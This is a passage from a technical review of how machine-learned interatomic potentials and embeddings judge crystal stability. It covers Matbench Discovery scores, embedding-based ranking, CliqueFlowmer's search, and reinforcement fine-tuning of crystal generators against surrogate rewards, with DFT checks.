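where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratio of 1.6 implies a $\kappa$ of about 19 per eV/atom. An unbiased surrogate with an error of 0.03 eV/atom would then be right about only 29% of the crystals it places exactly on the hull. The measured shares are similar. Among crystals predicted to lie within 5 meV/atom of the hull, 19–46% were stable for potentials trained on Materials Project data, and 12–30% for models that aren't potentials. The formula's predictions for the 65 models correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.96.

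A crystal that passes the screen by mistake has a predicted energy that is too low. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a case for language models that also applies to crystals. If a crystal lies one standard deviation of the surrogate's error above the hull, an unbiased surrogate passes it 16% of the time. When it passes, the prediction is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too low. Relaxation errors, which have a different cause, also tend to make the prediction too low and add to this error.

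The most extreme prediction has the largest error of this kind. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for design searches, uses Smith and Winkler's 2006 name for this effect, the optimizer's curse, and describes how the overstatement grows with the number of candidates and the variance of the error. In the example with both standard deviations at 0.10, the best of 100 candidates has a predicted hull distance of about −0.21 and an expected true value of about −0.03. The best of 10,000 has a predicted distance of about −0.39 and an expected true value of about −0.12. Screening more candidates therefore makes the top prediction less accurate, but the top-ranked crystal is more likely to be stable (about 96% for 10,000 candidates, against 65% for 100).

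If the error is equally large for all candidates, ranking them by predicted hull distance also ranks them by their chance of being stable, and only the predicted values need correcting. If the error varies with chemistry, the ranking goes wrong too. In the same pool, a crystal with a predicted hull distance of −0.12 and an error of 0.10 has a 42% chance of being stable, while one predicted at −0.05 with an error of 0.02 has a 98% chance. Ranking by predicted hull distance still puts the first crystal ahead of the second.

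### Matbench Discovery

Matbench Discovery, published as *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025), measures how well a model judges stability, as opposed to how well it predicts energies. Models that follow its rules may train on anything in the October 2022 release of the Materials Project, which holds about 154,000 crystals along with the snapshots from their relaxations.

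The test crystals come from the WBM dataset, which Wang, Botti and Marques built by replacing elements in Materials Project crystals with chemically similar ones and relaxing the results with DFT. They did this over five rounds, adding the stable crystals to the pool of starting structures each time, so crystals from later rounds differ more from the training data. Riebesell and colleagues removed 524 entries with implausible formation energies, 11,175 that matched a Materials Project entry in structure type and element placement, and all duplicates. This left 215,488 crystals, of which 32,942 (15.3%) lie on or below the Materials Project hull. The test set is deliberately larger than the training set, as it would be in a real screening campaign.

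For each test crystal, a model receives only the geometry from before the DFT relaxation, and has to predict the energy from after it. The two main scores are

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \text{acceleration factor} = \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{base rate}}$$

The acceleration factor is the number of stable crystals a group finds per DFT calculation, relative to picking candidates at random. Its maximum is one divided by the fraction of candidates that are stable, or about 6.5 when that fraction is 15.3%, so factors from test sets with different fractions aren't comparable.

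The benchmark counts a crystal as stable if it lies on or below the Materials Project hull, even if another WBM crystal is more stable. Only about 20,000 of the 33,000 crystals counted as stable stay on the hull when all the WBM crystals are added to it. Riebesell and colleagues call this less than half, but it is about 60%. They chose the fixed hull because otherwise each new candidate could change whether earlier ones count as stable.

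These are some of the results in the 2025 paper, all for models trained only on Materials Project data:

| Model | Added | F1 | Acceleration factor | Precision | Recall | Mean error (eV/atom) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eSEN-30M-MP | Mar 2025 | 0.831 | 5.26 | 0.804 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
| eqV2 S DeNS | Oct 2024 | 0.815 | 5.04 | 0.771 | 0.864 | 0.036 |
| ORB v2 MPtrj | Oct 2024 | 0.765 | 4.70 | 0.719 | 0.817 | 0.045 |
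| MACE-MP-0 | Jul 2023 | 0.669 | 3.78 | 0.577 | 0.796 | 0.057 |
| CHGNet | Mar 2023 | 0.613 | 3.36 | 0.514 | 0.758 | 0.063 |
| M3GNet | Sep 2022 | 0.569 | 2.88 | 0.441 | 0.803 | 0.075 |
| CGCNN | Dec 2022 | 0.507 | 2.86 | 0.436 | 0.605 | 0.138 |
| CGCNN+P | Feb 2023 | 0.500 | 2.56 | 0.392 | 0.693 | 0.113 |
| Random labels | | 0.185 | 1.00 | 0.154 | 0.232 | 0.124 |

In their December 2024 preprint, Riebesell and colleagues ranked six potentials highest, in the order eqV2 S DeNS, Orb, SevenNet, MACE, CHGNet and M3GNet. eSEN overtook eqV2 S DeNS the next spring. M3GNet, the 2022 model, already found 80% of the stable crystals, and recall changed little in later potentials. The improvement came almost entirely from precision, which rose from 0.44 to 0.80 as newer potentials misclassified fewer unstable crystals as stable.

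The two CGCNN rows show how an average error can mislead. CGCNN+P is the same network trained on distorted copies of each crystal to improve its predictions on unrelaxed input. Its mean error is smaller than CGCNN's, but it is a worse classifier because more of its predictions lie very close to the hull, where a small error can change whether a crystal is classified as stable. CGCNN has a larger mean error than a dummy model that always predicts the average energy (last row), but it still finds stable crystals almost three times as often as random selection.

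Riebesell and colleagues plotted each model's average error against the true distance from the hull. Close to the hull, in a region they call the "triangle of peril", the average error is larger than that distance, so an average-sized error in the wrong direction is enough to change the verdict. All the models were more likely to predict that a crystal 0.2 eV/atom above the hull was below it than to make the opposite error, and they all predicted more stable crystals than there were. Riebesell and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training data from the Materials Project, which has an unusually high share of stable crystals, and expected larger training sets with more high-energy structures to help.

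A campaign limited to 10,000 DFT calculations would get better results than these. Among the 10,000 crystals that each model ranked as most stable, eqV2 S DeNS reached an acceleration factor of 6.33, close to the maximum, and the weakest model's factor rose from 1.58 to 2.49. Near the top of the ranking, CHGNet was more precise than eqV2 S DeNS and several other newer potentials, but it fell behind further down, so the potential with the highest F1 may not be the best one for a short campaign.

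### Where the leaderboard stands now

By late November 2026, scores on the leaderboard that Riebesell and colleagues maintain were much higher. The leaderboard ranks models by a combined score, weighted 50% on F1, 40% on predictions of crystal vibrations and 10% on predictions of relaxed geometry.

| Rank | Potential | Added | F1 | Acceleration factor | Precision | Mean error (eV/atom) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
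| 1 | DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | Oct 2026 | 0.935 | 6.09 | 0.931 | 0.017 |
| 3 | DPA-4.1-Max-OAM | Oct 2026 | 0.933 | 6.16 | 0.942 | 0.017 |
| 8 | PET-OAM-XL | Jan 2026 | 0.924 | 6.08 | 0.929 | 0.019 |
| 11 | eSEN-30M-OAM | Mar 2025 | 0.925 | 6.07 | 0.928 | 0.018 |
| 23 | EquiformerV3+DeNS-MP | Apr 2026 | 0.863 | 5.48 | 0.838 | 0.029 |
| 42 | eqV2 M | Oct 2024 | 0.917 | 6.05 | 0.924 | 0.020 |
| 48 | CHGNet | Mar 2023 | 0.613 | 3.36 | 0.514 | 0.063 |

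The top of the leaderboard changes often. EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) announced that PET-OAM-XL was first in February 2026, but by November it was eighth. Rank is also a poor guide to how well a model screens for stability. eqV2 M is 42nd only because it predicts vibrations poorly, and it finds stable crystals nearly as well as the leaders.

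Most of the gain came with larger training sets, mainly OMat24 and a subset of Alexandria. Among models trained only on Materials Project data, EquiformerV3+DeNS-MP has the highest F1, but it is still well behind models trained on the larger sets. The bias towards stability has also gone, as Riebesell and colleagues expected. Matbench Discovery lists a recall of 0.923 and a precision of 0.928 for eSEN-30M-OAM, so the model predicts almost exactly the right number of stable crystals.

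The newer scores are harder to interpret, though, because the test crystals are no longer unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues found a structural counterpart in Alexandria for 99.4% of them, while 83% of the 8,000 candidates they made themselves had none. A counterpart in Alexandria isn't necessarily in a given potential's training set, so it is uncertain how much the overlap raises the scores.

A smaller share of these new candidates is also stable, which alone would reduce precision. The same table shows that eSEN-30M-OAM wrongly classifies 1.3% of the unstable crystals as stable. If each model kept the same recall and false positive rate when only 5.7% of candidates were stable, eSEN-30M-OAM's precision would drop from 93% to 81%, and CHGNet's from 51% to 26%.

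Kang and colleagues ran DFT on the 100 new candidates that the potential ORB-v3 ranked highest, and 98 were stable against the Materials Project hull. Only 52 remained stable when they added Alexandria's phases to the hull. The same change cut the stable share of one of their random samples from 5.8% to 1.7%. On the fuller hull, ORB-v3 was therefore about thirty times better than chance at picking out stable crystals. Nearly all its failures came from competing phases missing from the Materials Project hull, which the benchmark uses.

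Average error remains useful for comparing potentials. In the alloy benchmark, once Hart and Pursley removed the faulty elemental references, ranking the twelve potentials by stability verdicts instead of energy error changed their positions by less than one place on average. But average error can't replace testing a potential on the chemistry being screened. *FP-DeErr* (2026) reports that low average errors on standard benchmarks did not carry over to the hulls of complex chalcogenides (compounds of sulfur, selenium or tellurium).

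### A check on generated crystals

The WBM crystals come from element substitution, so they don't show how a surrogate handles the output of a generative model. Xu, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PLaID++*. PLaID++ is a language model that writes a crystal as text, giving its space group, its cell and one representative of each set of symmetry-equivalent atoms. Xu and colleagues trained it first on MP-20, then on pairs of its own crystals to favour the one that the potential eqV2 rated as more stable, or that was also novel. They evaluated the results with a different potential, eSEN-30M-OAM, to avoid grading the generator with the one used in its training.

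With eSEN energies, 22.3% of 10,000 generated crystals were rated stable and 7.7% stable, unique and novel. DFT relaxations of 1,000 of them chosen at random gave 19.1% and 13%. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise from 7.7% to 13% to the smaller sample, which contains fewer duplicates. They also cite a stable share of 12.4% for PLaID++ from LeMat-GenBench, about twice the 6.4% in the paper by Betala and colleagues, who recomputed their energy-based scores in November 2026 with a corrected set of potentials. The 12.4% figure is therefore probably out of date.

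The close agreement between 22.3% and 19.1% suggests that eSEN can stand in for DFT. Xu and colleagues also compared verdicts crystal by crystal, on a sample of 1,000 that they restricted to crystals within 0.2 eV/atom of the hull under DFT:

| Potential | Limit (eV/atom) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eSEN | 0 | 0.90 | 0.696 | 0.688 |
| eSEN | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.933 | 0.992 |
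| eqV2 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.591 | 0.818 |
| eqV2 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.915 | 0.992 |

At the strict limit, about three in ten of the crystals that eSEN called stable were not, and it missed about three in ten of those that were. These mistakes cancelled out, so the total was right. The share of a generator's crystals counted as stable can therefore be nearly correct even when many of the crystals listed as stable are not. That share is enough for comparing generators, but anyone who wants to make one of the crystals needs the list to be right. eqV2's mistakes didn't balance, and it called about 38% too many crystals stable.

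The three eSEN scores are consistent with one another only if about one in six of the sampled crystals was stable. Calling every crystal unstable would therefore have given an accuracy of about 0.84, compared with eSEN's 0.90.

It also explains why eSEN looks so much better at the looser limit. By the same arithmetic, roughly 60% of the sample lay within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull. eSEN wrongly passed about 12% of the crystals outside that limit, compared with about 6% of the unstable ones at the strict limit. Its precision still rose to 0.933 because most of the crystals qualified.

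The base rate can't explain the gap to Matbench Discovery, where the same potential has a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.923 at nearly the same share of stable crystals. Leaving out easy rejections changes neither precision nor recall, so the restriction to 0.2 eV/atom would matter only if it also removed many stable crystals far below the hull. More of the generated crystals may lie very close to the hull, or they may be less like eSEN's training data than the WBM crystals are. Differences between DFT settings could also flip verdicts near the hull. Xu and colleagues' figures aren't enough to separate these causes, but a group that screens generated crystals at the strict limit should expect a precision nearer 0.7 than 0.93.

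## Ranking and searching with learned embeddings

A learned potential turns a crystal into an embedding before it outputs an energy. Researchers also use these embeddings directly to predict other properties, measure how closely a generated set resembles known materials, and search for better crystals by changing the embedding instead of the atoms. However, an embedding describes a single crystal, and stability depends on what else the same atoms could form. When Gadallah and Ismail added competing phases, Mg₂IrH₆ moved from below the hull to well above it, but its embedding would have stayed the same.

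### Predicting properties from a frozen potential

Freezing a potential means keeping its parameters fixed and training only a small model on the numbers it computes internally. Natalija Stepurko and Joonatan Laulainen tested this approach in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026). They ran 154,875 Materials Project crystals through two potentials, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, saved what each layer computed for every atom and bond, and averaged these values over each crystal to get one vector per layer. They trained boosted decision trees on 80% of the crystals to predict nine properties from these vectors, and tested them on the other 20%. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of trees on 132 statistics computed from the chemical formula alone.

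The embeddings beat the baseline on all nine properties, including five that potentials aren't trained on, such as band gap. Typical errors were about 0.5 eV for band gap and 16 to 17 GPa for bulk modulus, small enough to separate metals from wide-gap insulators and stiff materials from soft ones.

Hull distance looks like another success at first. The score R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and it reached 0.948 for ORB-v3 and 0.960 for UMA-S. The typical error follows from R² and the standard deviation σ of the true values:

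$$\text{RMSE} = \sigma\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

Hull distances in the test set have a standard deviation of 0.45 eV/atom, so these scores correspond to errors of 103 and 90 meV/atom. Stepurko and Laulainen compare these errors with 67 meV/atom, the hull distance below which 90% of observed metastable crystals lie, and conclude that decisions near the hull need further checks. A small neural network trained on the same vectors cut the errors to 68 and 65 meV/atom, so some of the error came from the tree-based model.

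Embeddings are probably a worse way to estimate hull distance than predicted energies. The trees had mean absolute errors of 54 and 49 meV/atom. In the test by Betala and colleagues, Orb-v3 and UMA had mean errors of about 12 meV/atom when their predicted energies were compared with a DFT hull. The two tests used different crystals, but the gap is wide.

### How well the embeddings recover the best 1%

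Stepurko and Laulainen also simulated a screen. For each property, they took the 1% of test crystals with the best predicted values, about 310 crystals. For every property except hull distance, they counted how many of these belonged to the true best 1%. About 22% of the crystals tie at a hull distance of exactly zero, so there is no distinct best 1% for that property. They instead counted how many of the 310 lay on the hull or within a stated distance of it.

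| Shortlist: the 1% with the lowest predicted | What counts as a hit | Random choice | Formula only | ORB-v3 | UMA-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formation energy | In the true lowest 1% | 1% | 76% | 88% | 87% |
| Density | In the true lowest 1% | 1% | 5% | 84% | 82% |
| Hull distance | On the hull | 22% | 61% | 69% | 74% |
| Hull distance | Within 0.05 eV/atom of the hull | 51% | 88% | 96% | 97% |

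ORB-v3 embeddings recovered 69% of the 1% of test crystals with the highest bulk modulus, and UMA-S embeddings recovered 81%. However, only 2,571 test crystals had a bulk modulus value, so that 1% is about 26 crystals.

In the formula-only column, 61% of the shortlist lay on the hull, even though a model given only the formula can't distinguish two arrangements of the same atoms. Most of the improvement over random choice therefore came from information about which compositions tend to be stable. The embeddings added another 8 to 13 percentage points.

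The test is also retrospective. Every crystal in it was already in the Materials Project with a DFT energy, and Stepurko and Laulainen state that the results don't establish how well the method would discover new materials. It would probably do worse, because stable crystals are much rarer among new proposals than the 22% in this test. If 5% of candidates were stable and the same cutoff let through the same shares of stable and unstable crystals, the 69% and 74% would fall to about 29% and 35%.

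New crystals may also be unlike the training set. Stepurko and Laulainen applied the trees to 37,804 crystals from the OQMD database with no match in the Materials Project. For hull distance, R² fell to 0.01, no better than guessing the average. Differences between the databases' DFT settings aren't the main cause, because R² was about 0.86 on crystals found in both. The OQMD-only crystals lie further from the hull, with a median of 0.27 eV/atom against 0.05, and trees trained on OQMD reached an R² of only 0.16 to 0.30. Predictions of formation energy, which is a property of the crystal alone, lost little accuracy on the OQMD-only crystals.

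### Comparing a generated set with known materials

Developers of generators often want one number for how realistic a batch of crystals is. Metni and colleagues report that earlier studies compared generated crystals with a test set using structural fingerprints and the distributions of properties such as density. Newer scores compare the embeddings of the two sets instead.

Maximum mean discrepancy starts from a function *k* that gives a high value for two similar crystals and a low value for two different ones. For generated crystals *g* and reference crystals *r*, it averages *k* over pairs:

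$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(g,g')} + \overline{k(r,r')} - 2\,\overline{k(g,r)}$$

If the two sets come from the same distribution, a generated crystal is as similar to a reference crystal as to another generated one, and the terms cancel. The Fréchet distance instead summarises each set by its mean embedding μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the embeddings spread and in which directions:

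$$d^2 = \lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

With an embedding of only one number, this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

Suppose that number happens to track hull distance, and that the known crystals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator that copies known crystals scores a perfect 0. Generators with the same spread but a mean of +0.5 or −0.5 both score 0.25, although the second generator's crystals are, on average, closer to stability than the known ones. The score depends on the size of the shift but not its direction, so copying scores better than either. Betala and colleagues also object that similarity to a reference distribution often rewards memorisation instead of novelty.

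A Fréchet score can also miss differences between crystals that its embedding doesn't capture. *WyckoffDiff* (2025) uses the Fréchet Wrenformer distance, whose embeddings come from a network given only which elements occupy which symmetry sites. Rock salt with its cell edges cut in half would get the same embedding as ordinary rock salt, although its atoms would be far too close together. Park and Walsh, in *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), take embeddings from a network trained on full crystal structures, and rightly report the Fréchet score separately from the share of crystals within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull.

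Distance in an embedding also gives weight to directions that have little to do with energy. Rignanese (2026), in *How many dimensions does chemical identity need?*, studied this for single elements by passing all chemical information through a few numbers per element and measuring how well a model could still predict formation energies. Fifteen published element embeddings, including some from universal potentials, needed at least twice as many numbers as an embedding learned for the task. Rignanese explains that an embedding built from element substitutions contains the relevant information, but its leading directions aren't the ones that formation energy depends on. Two crystals can therefore be close in such an embedding and still differ in energy.

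Resemblance to known crystals is some guide to stability, since most known crystals are stable or nearly so. In *Crys-JEPA*, Nian Liu and colleagues sorted 100,000 crystals from ten generators by their fingerprint distance from the training set. As distance increased, stability fell steadily and novelty rose, so the share of crystals that were stable, unique and novel barely changed. Selecting the crystals nearest to known ones therefore raises the stability rate mostly by selecting crystals that are already known.

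### An embedding trained on energy

Liu and colleagues tried to fix this by training an embedding, called Crys-JEPA, in which distance reflects energy. Training pushes two crystals apart more strongly the more their formation energies differ. To score a candidate, the method averages the squared distances between the candidate's embedding and those of all training crystals made of the same elements or a subset of them. It treats a small average as a sign of stability.

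This test can misrank candidates by stability, as the A₃B example shows. The known phases there are A and B at 0 eV/atom and AB at −1.00. If embedding distance tracked energy difference exactly, the best possible score would go to a candidate at their average, −0.33, which is 0.17 above the hull. A candidate at −0.55 would score worse, even though it would be a new stable phase, 0.05 below the hull. The method ignores the hull and treats all the known phases alike, so it favours energies near their average over low ones.

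It worked well in practice all the same. Liu and colleagues generated crystals with a simple diffusion model, relaxed them with a learned potential, kept the valid, unique and novel ones, ranked those, and trained the model further on the best-ranked. They repeated this with four ranking signals. A separate potential, MatterSim, judged the results with a limit of 0.1 eV/atom:

| Ranking signal | Stable | Novel | Stable, unique and novel | Time to score 10,000 crystals |
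| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 48.4% | 78.0% | 27.8% | |
| Fingerprint distance | 53.1% | 72.9% | 22.9% | 1,652 s |
| CHGNet hull distance | 74.7% | 77.4% | 39.8% | 339 s |
| eSEN hull distance | 77.2% | 80.2% | 44.0% | 844 s |
| Crys-JEPA distance | 76.6% | 83.3% | 45.2% | 49 s |

The generator did worse with fingerprint ranking than with no ranking. Crys-JEPA did about as well as eSEN, since the difference in the last rates is within the reported variation. Its speed is less useful than it looks in the table, because the pipeline has already relaxed every crystal with a potential before ranking, which also gives an energy.

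DFT and MatterSim gave similar success rates. Of 1,000 crystals from the retrained model, 48.1% were stable, unique and novel under DFT and 45.2% under MatterSim. For MatterGen, the rates were 30.8% under DFT and 34.6% under MatterSim. With a larger training set, the retrained model scored 64.1% under DFT and 64.7% under MatterSim. These results use the loose limit, at which surrogates are usually right, and they cover a generator's whole output, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

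### Searching an embedding: CliqueFlowmer

Ranking can only choose among crystals that a generator has already proposed. Kuba, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Materials Optimization with CliqueFlowmer*, change the embedding itself until a predictor rates it highly, and then turn it back into a crystal. They trained one model to lower formation energy and another to lower band gap, both on MP-20. The method has five steps:

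1. **Encode.** A neural network compresses a crystal's cell, elements and atomic positions into 121 numbers, however many atoms it has. Training also keeps the embeddings clustered around the origin.
2. **Predict.** A second network predicts the target property from the embedding. It splits the 121 numbers into eight overlapping groups, or cliques, and adds up one prediction per group. The search can then combine a good value for one group with a good value for another, even if no known crystal has both.
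3. **Optimise.** Starting from 10,000 known crystals, the program makes 2,000 small changes to each embedding. For each change it tries 20 random shifts and their opposites, ranks all 40 by predicted property, and moves towards the better ones. It also shrinks the embedding slightly towards the origin, where the training crystals lie. The strength of this pull is called weight decay.
4. **Keep the top 10%.** In the variant CliqueFlowmer-Top, the program keeps only the tenth of the optimised embeddings with the best predicted values.
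5. **Decode.** One network writes out the elements in order, and a flow model then fills in the cell and the positions.

The filter comes before decoding because decoding is slow. For 1,000 crystals, optimisation took 74 seconds and decoding took 1,192.

Kuba and colleagues tried replacing the random shifts in step 3 with shifts in the exact direction in which the neural network's prediction falls fastest. In a test on 100 crystals, this sharply raised the formation energy of the decoded crystals. They explain that following the exact gradient leads to embeddings where the predictor is wrong, whereas comparing predictions over a small region smooths out some of its errors. Interpolating between the embeddings of known materials didn't work either. Across ten pairs, the formation energy tended to be higher between the two materials, with a peak near the middle.

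Decoding adds another source of error. When Kuba and colleagues encoded 100 crystals and decoded them without any optimisation, 80% came back as the same structure. For the rest, the decoder produced a different crystal from the one whose property was predicted.

### What DFT found

For the main comparison, Kuba and colleagues relaxed every crystal with M3GNet and counted as stable only those at or below the hull. They compared CliqueFlowmer with four generators that don't optimise a property. Because DFT is expensive, they then used it on only 100 crystals per method, the ones with the lowest hull distances according to M3GNet. The results for the band-gap task were:

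| Method | S.U.N. rate with M3GNet, all samples | S.U.N. crystals under DFT, of 100 preselected | The same, with metastable crystals counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CliqueFlowmer-Top | 69.4% | 0 | 3 |
| CliqueFlowmer | 61.3% | 0 | 2 |
| DiffCSP | 18.6% | 2 | 27 |
| DiffCSP++ | 18.5% | 7 | 33 |
| MatterGen | 17.6% | 6 | 38 |
| CrystalFormer | 12.8% | 15 | 47 |

DFT largely reversed the M3GNet ranking. CrystalFormer moved from last to first, and the two versions of CliqueFlowmer moved from the top to the bottom. In the final column, the reversal is exact except for the two CliqueFlowmer rows. With 100 crystals per method, the differences between 2, 6 and 7 could be due to chance, but the difference between 0 and 15 is too large for that.

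In the first two columns of figures, the M3GNet rates cover all samples and the DFT counts cover a preselected 100, so they don't show a fall in the rate from 69.4% to zero. The preselection makes the result more striking, because M3GNet had classified more than 6,000 of CliqueFlowmer's 10,000 crystals as stable. All of the best 100 must therefore have passed its test, and DFT confirmed none of them. The preselection also limits the result, because picking the lowest predictions also picks crystals with large errors, as the previous section explained. Some of the crystals outside the best 100 may be stable, and estimating how many would have required a random sample.

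Kuba and colleagues knew that their M3GNet rates were too high, but assumed that the same was true for every method. That would have left the ranking intact. The assumption failed, probably because M3GNet had a part in so much of CliqueFlowmer's design. The band-gap objective includes a penalty for any formation energy above −0.2 eV/atom:

$$f = \Delta_{\text{gap}} + 20\,\max(0,\; E_f + 0.2)$$

The search therefore also pushed down a predicted formation energy. Kuba and colleagues then chose the weight decay that gave the best mix of property value and M3GNet-predicted stability, and they used M3GNet again to evaluate the final crystals. The four other generators were not tuned this way in the study, so their crystals had less chance of benefiting from M3GNet's errors. On Matbench Discovery, fewer than half of the crystals M3GNet predicts to be stable are stable.

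### Why the formation-energy gain survived

The properties CliqueFlowmer optimised held up much better under DFT than the stability of its crystals did. In the formation-energy task, its crystals averaged −0.81 eV/atom with M3GNet, about 1.4 to 1.5 eV/atom lower than the other generators' crystals. For the 100 preselected crystals, DFT gave an average of −2.43 eV/atom, 1.75 to 1.96 eV/atom lower than for the other generators. CliqueFlowmer-Top's average was lower still, at −2.87 eV/atom. In the band-gap task, DFT gave an average gap of 0.20 eV for CliqueFlowmer's crystals, against 0.77 to 1.00 eV for the other generators' crystals.

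The absolute M3GNet values can't be right. The known crystals that the search started from averaged +0.46 eV/atom, but their true average can't exceed +0.1, because MP-20 holds only crystals within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull and the hull never lies above zero. The reference energies are probably shifted. A constant shift cancels when one method's average is subtracted from another's, and the remaining gap is nearly twenty times M3GNet's mean error of 0.075 eV/atom on Matbench Discovery. Errors of that size are too small to obscure the gap, but they can easily change which side of the hull a crystal is on.

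A low formation energy is also weak evidence of stability. Betala and colleagues note that selecting for it favours strongly bonded compounds of electronegative elements, and that known phases in the same chemical systems also have low energies. In the formation-energy task, DFT calculations identified 2 stable new crystals among CliqueFlowmer's 100 and none among CliqueFlowmer-Top's, even though the latter had lower formation energies.

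Kuba and colleagues add that CliqueFlowmer's stable or metastable crystals have better property values than those from the other generators. The figures support this for formation energy, but they are based on 12 crystals for CliqueFlowmer and 4 for CliqueFlowmer-Top.

### What early stopping changed

To see how far tuning on M3GNet had distorted the results, Kuba and colleagues repeated the search with 1,000 steps instead of 2,000. Each cell gives the result for 2,000 steps, then for 1,000:

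| Task and variant | S.U.N. rate with M3GNet | S.U.N. crystals under DFT, of 100 | The same, with metastable crystals counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formation energy | 14.4% → 8.3% | 2 → 5 | 12 → 21 |
| Formation energy, top 10% | 13.4% → 7.6% | 0 → 8 | 4 → 24 |
| Band gap | 61.3% → 28.4% | 0 → 0 | 2 → 7 |
| Band gap, top 10% | 69.4% → 30.7% | 0 → 1 | 3 → 7 |

In every row, the M3GNet rate was roughly half as high with the shorter search, but more crystals were within 0.1 eV/atom of the DFT hull. A developer who looked only at M3GNet would have kept the longer search, even though it did worse on stability. The best of the shorter runs found 8 stable new crystals, about as many as MatterGen and DiffCSP++ but fewer than CrystalFormer's 15.

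The shorter search lost some of the band-gap improvement, with the DFT average rising from 0.20 to 0.42 eV. Formation energy rose from −2.43 to −2.15 eV/atom without the filter and fell from −2.87 to −3.25 eV/atom with it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps, because Kuba and colleagues also used M3GNet to retune the weight decay from 0.4 to 0.2 for the shorter run.

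## What happens when a generator is optimised against a surrogate

CliqueFlowmer's search altered the embeddings of crystals without changing the trained networks, whereas reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator produces a batch of crystals, a surrogate scores each one (the reward), and an update makes crystals like the high scorers more likely in the next batch. After hundreds of rounds, most of the output consists of crystals with high surrogate scores, and some of those scores are high only because the surrogate is wrong.

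### How a predicted energy becomes a reward

Cao and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Materials Design*, used the simplest reward, *r*, which is the hull distance predicted by the potential Orb with its sign reversed. Their generator, CrystalFormer, writes out a crystal's space group, then its elements and positions, then its cell. Training maximises the average of

$$r(x) - \tau \ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

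over the crystals *x* that the generator produces. Here *p* is the probability that the trained generator produces *x*, and *p*₀ is the probability under the original one. The second term averages to a quantity called the KL divergence, which penalises drift from the original generator. Without it, the best strategy would be to produce the top-scoring crystal over and over. With it, the best possible generator is

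$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\tau}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting *p*\* into the objective turns it into τ ln *Z* minus τ times the divergence between *p* and *p*\*, which is zero only when the two match.

Under this formula, an error that lowers the predicted energy raises a crystal's probability as much as a real drop of the same size. Cao and Wang set τ to 0.1, so each 0.1 eV/atom reduction in the predicted hull distance makes a crystal 2.7 times as likely. An error of 0.94 eV/atom, the size of MACE-MPA's error on the collapsed iron cell, would make a crystal about 12,000 times as likely.

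Ordinary errors also inflate the apparent improvement. Suppose they are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and independent of the true hull distance, which has standard deviation *s*. At the optimum, the average true distance falls by *s*²/τ, but the average predicted distance falls by (*s*² + σ²)/τ. If *s* is 0.10 eV/atom and σ is 0.05 eV/atom, a fifth of the apparent improvement is error. Screening also favours errors, but only among the crystals it receives, whereas training changes which crystals are generated. A failure that a screen would meet once in ten thousand crystals can therefore come to fill a batch.

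Cao and Wang's training raised the share of crystals within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull from 44.7% to 73.4%, and the S.U.N. rate from 15.3% to 21.6%. Orb supplied both the reward and these scores, so the gains may reflect better crystals, exploitation of Orb's errors, or both. The only DFT test was in a second experiment, which rewarded the product of predicted band gap and predicted dielectric constant (a measure of how strongly a material polarises in an electric field). After using Orb to filter out unstable crystals, Cao and Wang ran DFT on the 50 with the highest products, and 26 lay within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull. They warn that training on a faulty reward will produce high-scoring structures that fail in DFT or in the laboratory.

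### Keeping the energy out of the reward

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, describe MatInvent, a method that fine-tunes MatterGen and uses the surrogate's energy only as a filter. In each round the generator produces 64 crystals, MatterSim relaxes them, and the program keeps those that are unique, novel and within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull. It then computes the target property for 16 of these and trains on the best half, along with some high scorers from earlier rounds. A falsely low energy can get a crystal past the filter, but it doesn't improve the crystal's ranking for training.

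The property model is still open to the same problem. In a search for insulators with a wide band gap and a high dielectric constant, Chen and colleagues predicted both properties with neural networks. The band-gap network was trained on about 155,000 DFT values, but the dielectric network was trained on only 7,227 and had an R² of 0.40. After 240 rounds, they ran DFT on the 200 crystals with the highest predicted product of band gap and dielectric constant. Over 95% met the band-gap target of 3 eV, but only about 20% met the dielectric target of 30, and 17 crystals met all the criteria. Even so, the DFT values were well above those of the original generator, so optimising against a weak model still moved the generator in roughly the right direction.

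DFT would be the safest reward, but Cao and Wang rule it out because scoring crystals in batches of 1,000 would take too much compute. *Riemannian Flow Models with Reinforcement Learning for Molecular Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) also calls DFT the most reliable signal but impractical, and acknowledges that relaxing the reference crystals with UMA and then rewarding with UMA is partly circular. Compute is less of an obstacle for MatInvent, which needs few evaluations. Chen and colleagues ran 1,600 DFT band-gap calculations over 100 rounds of training, though they still used MatterSim to decide which crystals were stable enough to reach that step.

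### A reward built from hull distance

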